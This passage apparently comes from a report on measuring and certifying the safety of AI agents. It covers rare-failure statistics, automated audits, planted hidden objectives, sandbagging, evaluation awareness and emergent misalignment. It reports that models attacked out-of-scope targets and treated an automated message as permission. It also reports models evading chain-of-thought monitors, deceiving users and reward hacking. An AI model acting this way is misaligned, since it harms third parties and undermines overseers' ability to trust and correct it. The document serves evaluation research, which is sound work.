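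They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of the rate in the simulated environment. Differences between the environments are a serious problem for testing agents, which depend on tools for almost everything they do.

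### Failures too rare to test for

Even a perfect sample may be too small. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued this about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Testing a program to the airliner standard would require three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000.

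Butler and Finelli also rejected a common workaround, having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions do not fail independently. Proving independence would again take an impractical amount of testing.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

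Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since gathered mileage on this scale, mostly while carrying the public. Its figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles with no human driver. Compared with Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the same areas, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. Waymo chose the comparison, but outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports it must file with the US regulator.

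This is good evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. The 127 million miles driven is less than half of Kalra and Paddock's figure, which also assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Human death rates include crashes like this, whoever was at fault. With two deaths, it would take about 580 million miles to support the same claim.

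The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo kept changing its software during those miles. A low crash rate does not show that the cars stop for school buses, because a car can illegally pass many buses without hitting anyone.

### Test runs that resemble each other

The requirement of 30,000 failure-free tasks assumes that the tasks are independent, but few developers will write 30,000 different tasks. A developer might instead write 300 scenarios and run the agent 100 times on each. Every run of a scenario involves the same files, instructions and temptations, so an agent that stays within its authorised scope once will probably do so again.

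Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario has the same result. With m runs per scenario, a total of N runs is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.1, the developer's 30,000 runs are worth 30,000 / 10.9, or about 2,750. Without any failures, they show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 900, not 1 in 10,000. The table applies the same correlation to other designs.

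| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 15,800 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 2,970 | 1 in 990 |

Running each scenario ten times as often hardly improves the bound, so the developer should spend the money on new scenarios.

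When a test has no failures, the correction is only a rule of thumb, because the exact bound depends on how failures cluster. The bound for 300 scenarios is about 1 in 2,300 if the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, but 1 in 100 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. A test without failures also provides no way to estimate ρ, so the developer would have to estimate it from something that did fail, such as an earlier version of the agent.

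Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when given the worst of the 25 rewordings. A developer who ran only the original wording 10,000 times would probably have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

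### Small rates at large scale

Even a well-supported limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks allows 10,000 failures a day if people use the agent 100 million times a day. To keep the expected number below one a day, the rate would have to be under 1 in 100 million, and showing this would take 300 million independent tasks without a failure. Angell and colleagues note that people already send language models billions of queries a day.

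An average failure rate does not distinguish trivial failures from severe ones, or show whether failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated in a few that fail almost every time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate directly how often rare, severe failures occur.

### Making rare failures common

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. They alter the numbers inside a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then sample answers from the altered copy and estimate the original model's rate as the average of

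h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy does. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each time the copy gives that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which also showed how misleading a single answer can be. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but with 10,000 attempts on each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

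The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have, and it relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from fairly small models. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a task, and multiplying the probability ratios from every step can make the estimate very unstable.

The harder problem is to estimate how often a rare input will trigger a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in models with one to four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word), using tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model and found the true probabilities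 by running it 4.3 billion times.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it fails if the search never finds an input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton's alternative does not need such an input, because it fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often activations from that distribution would produce the token. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching adaptively through activations, which, unlike text, can vary in arbitrarily small steps.

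*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only the model's answers. The method sends the model random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar prompts and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times in a row, the remaining prompts represent the worst 1 in 1,000. The researchers used it to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Some of these estimates used only 200 prompts.

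This method works well for answer length because an answer can be slightly or extremely long, so each round has something to build on. But an agent that pays the wrong account may show no milder version of the fault first. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, drawn with the help of a second language model, and changing that model changes the estimated rates. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures for comparing models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

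### Forecasting from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none may have occurred. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 will usually look harmless if a tester tries it once, but it is a thousand times as likely to produce the behaviour as one with p = 0.000001.

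They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of this share:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, about one query should exceed the score at which S is 1/n. Solving for that score and converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst query:

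ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in a test, 1 query in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. On the line through these two points, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecast p is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and made forecasts from as few as 100 of them. They also wrote system prompts for different jobs and measured how often each prompt led Claude to answer multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as gaining power. The table compares their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 50 means the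 forecast was typically 50 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst query produces a particular dangerous answer | 50 times | 240 times |
| Share of queries that often produce a dangerous keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer in the whole deployment | 20 times | 330 times |
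| Chance of a misaligned choice under the worst system prompt | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,600 times |

Most forecasts behind the first row were more accurate than its average suggests. In that setting, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. Only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter for a certificate because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

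Applying the method to an agent's authorised scope would take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate p for a fixed answer in one pass through the model, but an agent can leave its scope in countless ways, so the developer would have to run each task many times. Even 100 runs would not distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which could reduce the number of runs if someone can make it work for long tasks.

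### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They believe the same line could extend to billions of queries, since each tenfold increase is only one more step along the graph. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) question this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, because the forecast depends on the line staying straight well beyond the test data and on the test including the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores in use.

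Another experiment applied the forecast to real prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that the dataset marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst of another 2,050 by a factor of about 60. This forecast extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts, a much smaller increase than in most of the earlier experiments.

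The difference may lie in where the queries came from. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instruction, so the small and large sets contained similar queries. Real users' queries are more varied. Suppose 1 task in 5,000 leads an agent to a web page that an attacker has altered. A test of 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of including no such page, in which case the line will describe only how the agent behaves on ordinary pages. At a million tasks a day, the agent will meet about 200 altered pages daily.

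Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and greatly reduced the risk that the model would reveal the password.

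A certifier should treat such a model with some caution, because the developer trained it on the measure the certificate relies on. In an early version without safeguards, the forecast improved partly because the model became more dangerous. The highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking with measurements not used in training. In one such check, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

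The training still needs examples of the rare inputs, or at least examples from the deployment where they occur. Attackers make this harder because they change their methods in response to the model. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. If a test contains no altered web pages, no calculation based on its results can show how the agent will handle them, so somebody has to think of that attack and try it.

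## Adversarial audits and how well they find hidden faults

An adversarial audit is a search for the cases where a behaviour fails worst, whereas a random sample shows how often it fails in ordinary use. The auditor, who may be a person or another AI model, chooses each prompt based on the last answer, dropping approaches that lead nowhere and pursuing promising ones. The auditor can also write a web page like one an attacker has altered, which a random sample may not include.

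Audits are good at refuting claims but poor at supporting numerical ones. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that "the agent never leaves its authorised scope". The failure rate in an audit, however, depends on how hard the auditor tried to cause failures, so it is a poor estimate of the rate in use. A clean audit is also hard to interpret, because the auditor may have missed a fault. To measure how often auditors miss faults, researchers secretly train "planted behaviours" into a test model for auditors to find.

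### One automated audit, step by step

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one model audits another. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary English of a scenario and what to look for. In one published example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth-management firm and asks the target (the model under audit) to recommend investments. The target can read the client files and learn from one of them that the firm will update the system the next day to favour high-risk investments for every client, because these bring in more fees. The researcher wants to know whether the target will act to preserve its current goals.

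The auditor then builds this scenario by writing the target's system prompt, playing the user and inventing tools, such as one for opening files. No files exist, so when the target tries to open one, the auditor returns made-up contents. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, for example to try a different approach after the target refuses a request. This usually works better than arguing.

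A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript. It picks out quotations, then uses them to write a summary and score the target on 36 scales, including deception of users and self-preservation. Making the judge quote first substantially reduced the number of details it invented. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts, revises the seed instruction and runs the audit again.

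Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, staged obviously artificial scenes or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic reduced these faults without eliminating them. The scenario can also make an audit's results misleading. In some audits, models tried to report their fictional employers for "wrongdoing" that the files described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The models may have been responding to a familiar kind of story, which a certifier could not tell from the scores alone.

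Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, using every combination of five models as auditor and judge. This produced 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own developer. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the scenarios do not try to elicit the behaviour being scored. The scores can help a buyer compare two models, but they cannot be used as the failure rate on a certificate.

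*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes a narrower approach. A researcher specifies one behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios for it and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. This is closer to what certification requires, although the scenarios still come from the tool rather than from customers' work.

In January 2026 Anthropic released Petri 2.0, with 70 new scenarios and measures to make them more realistic. A later version incorporates Bloom and can use the system prompt and surrounding software from a real product. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation group, so that the tool will be independent of any developer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now includes more than 170 seed instructions.

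### Planted faults as a test of auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The model favoured answers it predicted the automated graders used in training would reward, including answers that exploited the graders' mistakes. The researchers then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could be due to either the access or the team's skill.

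The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a similar game to evaluate ten detection methods on models trained to sandbag, meaning to do worse on tests than they could. Conversation alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start each audit with no memory of the last. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some are easy to see, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain settings, as with one model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

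The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations, and in others by training them on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a more effective or a less effective method. This gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a set of tools, investigated a target model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. This is a lenient standard, because in a real audit somebody would have to follow up all ten. The agent could always chat with the target, and the table shows how its success rate changed when the researchers added one more tool.

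| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text outside the chat format; a helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages; a helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the opening words of the target's answer; a helper model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| The 50 highest-scoring transcripts from earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
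| A change to the target's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the techniques in the three best rows did no better than chat, at about 35%. The agent often did not use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available without a helper, the agent never tried it.

The Petri transcripts helped the agent find some behaviours but made it worse at finding others. With them, it identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a bias about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often, and much of that questioning followed ideas from Petri. Petri's standard scenarios concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so an auditor who relies on them may overlook more ordinary faults.

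The target's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers do not know which of these groups their own models resemble.

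### What a clean audit is worth

With a detection rate, a certifier can calculate how much a clean audit should change their opinion. Suppose the auditor finds a fault with probability d if there is one, and never reports a fault that does not exist. If the probability of a fault was π before the audit, the probability after a clean audit is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

If the prior probability of a fault is π = 20%, a clean audit with a detection rate of 58% reduces it to 9.5%. With a detection rate of 22%, a clean audit reduces it only to about 16%, so the certifier learns very little.

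Repeating the audit helps less than it might seem, because success depends heavily on the fault. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find a fault 89% of the time. But in one version of a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, plain chat found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find it about 28% of the time. An audit should therefore combine several tools, since varying the tools helps more than repeating the same one, just as varying test scenarios helps more than rerunning the same scenario.

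### Inspecting a model's internals

An auditor with access to the weights can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. An activation oracle is a second model that describes activations in words. Steering adds numbers to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty.

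Tools that read a model's internals can provide leads that conversation misses. In the model with the bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 without access to the internals.

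On average, tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the weaker concealment training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one model that had learned to write programs that cheat by memorising the answers to tests. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. They also report that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

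The poor averages partly reflect the agent's skill, so better auditors may get more from the same tools. Certification faces a more basic limit. The researchers recorded activations on 50 general prompts, which may not reveal a fault that appears only in unusual situations. Nobody has a full list of the features that a dangerous model would contain, so a certifier cannot confirm that they are all absent. Even a clear feature shows only that the model represents a topic. For now, inspection can direct an audit and help explain its findings, but it cannot measure how often the model will act badly.

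### Faults that nobody planted

Success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model in a short extra round of training, which earlier research found changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more diffuse and harder to find. But accidental faults may be easier to find in another respect, because many of them are not hidden, whereas the researchers trained their models to deny the behaviour.

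Anthropic tested whether Bloom could tell normal Claude models from versions instructed to show one of ten quirks, and Bloom succeeded for nine. The tenth was self-promotion, and a manual review showed that the normal model promoted itself about as much. Auditors have also found real faults. Petri's first trial found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at high rates, though mostly in extreme scenarios. But a list of discovered faults doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many the auditors missed.

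At least one serious fault came to light by accident. In July 2026, models taking a routine test of hacking skills at AISI acted against real people and organisations that had no part in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that the intended target depends on.<br>

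Once auditors knew about this fault, they could look for it. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) applies the same kind of test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide for such tests but regards searching for entirely new failures as an open problem. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, another fault auditors already knew to look for.

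### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for audits because the scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour are often the least believable. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this kind of measure with OpenAI in a study published in September 2025. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Test results can therefore be much more trustworthy for one version of a model than for another, so a certifier should measure awareness again after each round of training.

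This count misses any model that recognises a test without saying so in writing. It also depends on how well the grader understands the chain of thought. AISI's tools sometimes overlooked GPT-6 Astra's remarks about being in a simulation because its reasoning reads so differently from that of earlier models. Grading each message separately gave better results.

The second measure tests whether a model can tell test transcripts from real ones when given a mixture of both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish AISI's simulated runs from real deployment data. This measure can reveal an ability that a model does not mention, but a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. The third measure compares an audit transcript with a real one and records which seems more realistic.

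None of these measures shows whether awareness changed what the model did. To find that out, researchers have to vary how realistic a test is and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The newest figures from developers show evaluation awareness rising. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document on safety tests that accompanies a release, that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, and that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes its approach. Two models are weak evidence for that forecast. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, so counting a model's remarks about being tested may become less reliable as awareness increases.

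### Making tests harder to recognise

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clues that can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The first kind belongs to the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing these clues would remove the temptation the test is meant to present. The second kind comes from a carelessly built simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results. Petri 2.0 tries to filter out only the second kind.

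Another way to make audits harder to recognise is to build them from real materials. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave the Petri auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real products. In audits for reward hacking, the realism win rate, which measures how often an audit compares favourably with real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, perhaps because awareness of being audited had little effect on that behaviour, or because the audits were still too easy to recognise for the improvement to matter.

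Developers can also start from work that people have given a model, as OpenAI did when it replayed ChatGPT conversations to predict misbehaviour rates. When OpenAI simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra in its coding agent, Codex, graders flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported a purpose-built test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. It found that, without the released product's safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The improvement was much smaller in the simulated Codex deployment, which is probably the better guide to everyday coding.

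### GPT-6 Astra and its authorised scope

AISI's test of scope gave the opposite ranking. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises with a stated list of permitted targets. In the scenarios, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. An internal version of Petri simulated everything, so the models could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to block such attacks, to measure the models' own behaviour.

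GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. The gap between Astra and Sol would be too wide to attribute to chance even if the five runs of each scenario counted as one result.

However, the figures depend on ability as well as willingness. They count only runs that reached the final stage, and some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier one. A less capable model could therefore score well because it failed to finish an attack. For the same reason, 29.2% is a lower limit on how often Astra would have reached the final stage with more time.

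OpenAI maintains in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results can be correct, since they come from different scenarios. A model may learn to stay within scope in situations like the one that caused an incident and still exceed it in others. A developer who used only OpenAI's test would have recorded no failures. The disagreement shows how much a certificate depends on the operating domain.

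Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. On the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. If those runs were independent, the true rate would lie between about 2% and 20%, still far above the 1 in 10,000 in the running example. Customers can already add this sentence, but a certificate would then have to list it as a condition.

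Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on these ten scenarios. Since nobody was supervising, it always received the same automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The Model Spec requires an agent that is unsure of its scope to ask, so Astra would have scored highly on a test that rewarded only asking. The developer has to define what counts as permission and who can give it.

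AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the study. Recognising the test may have made Astra behave worse, because it sometimes justified an attack by arguing that the target was not real. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Astra's stated reasons are not always reliable. In one run it claimed that a code was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It often stated that it should treat the effects of its actions as real, as OpenAI specifies for simulations, but then did not consistently hold back.

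Souly and colleagues wrote scenarios that were likely to elicit the fault, so 29.2% is not Astra's failure rate in ordinary use. But if Astra behaved the same way outside the simulation, and such situations arose in more than about 1 task in 2,900, those tasks alone would put its overall failure rate above 1 in 10,000. An audit cannot show how common such tasks are, so the developer would have to estimate this from a sample of real tasks.

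## Experiments on why trained behaviours do not hold

A test result describes one version of a model in the situations the testers chose. Researchers have run many experiments on why a model can pass tests for a behaviour and later fail to show it. Some causes lie in the original training, and others in what developers and customers do to the model afterwards.

### When several rules fit the training examples

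Training examples don't state the rule behind them, so if two rules give the same answer in every example, the model may learn either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the right end. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but learned the wrong goal.

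More tests of the same kind cannot reveal this error, because fetching the coin and running to the end look identical when the coin is at the end. An AI agent could misgeneralise its authorised scope in the same way. If the spending limit appears in the system prompt in every training example, the agent may learn to obey only limits in system prompts, when the developer meant it to obey any limit the user sets. It could pass 30,000 tasks of the familiar kind and still ignore a limit that a user mentions halfway through a conversation. Developers can address this by varying the examples and the tests, but somebody first has to think of the unintended rule.

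### Emergent misalignment

Later training can also disturb a behaviour that a model learned correctly. This can happen during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a particular job. It can also happen when a developer updates its own model. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

That year Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow task can damage behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the version in the journal *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as suggesting that AI should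 enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

The 20% rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still a large change from training on programming alone. A copy trained on secure code did not show it, and neither, it seemed, did a copy trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. This suggested that the damage came from the undisclosed harm in the examples and not from the code itself.

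In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers, which a developer checking the data is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

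Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader favoured wrong answers. In a more realistic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. For an agent authorised to act only within a set scope, those two changes would matter more than alarming answers to philosophical questions.

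### Which models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, comparing a version of each trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in only one. Across all the models, the effect increased with size.

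Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of harmful or incorrect examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they define the shift as

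(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance from 20% to 100%. The table gives averages over the 13 sets. Capability is the average score on three ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift, all misbehaviours | Shift in deception | Shift in help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Change in capability (percentage points) |
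|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The two studies' results differ partly because insecure code is a weak trigger. In the larger set of experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions, while training on other examples had much stronger effects. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each set of examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a second run can give a different result. Some of the shift in Ministral may reflect lost ability.

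Models with the same overall misalignment score can also differ in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one misbehaviour, most often deception. A developer therefore cannot use a general score to show that a fine-tuned agent still keeps to its scope. The study measured eight behaviours, and keeping to scope was not one of them.

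### Why the damage spreads

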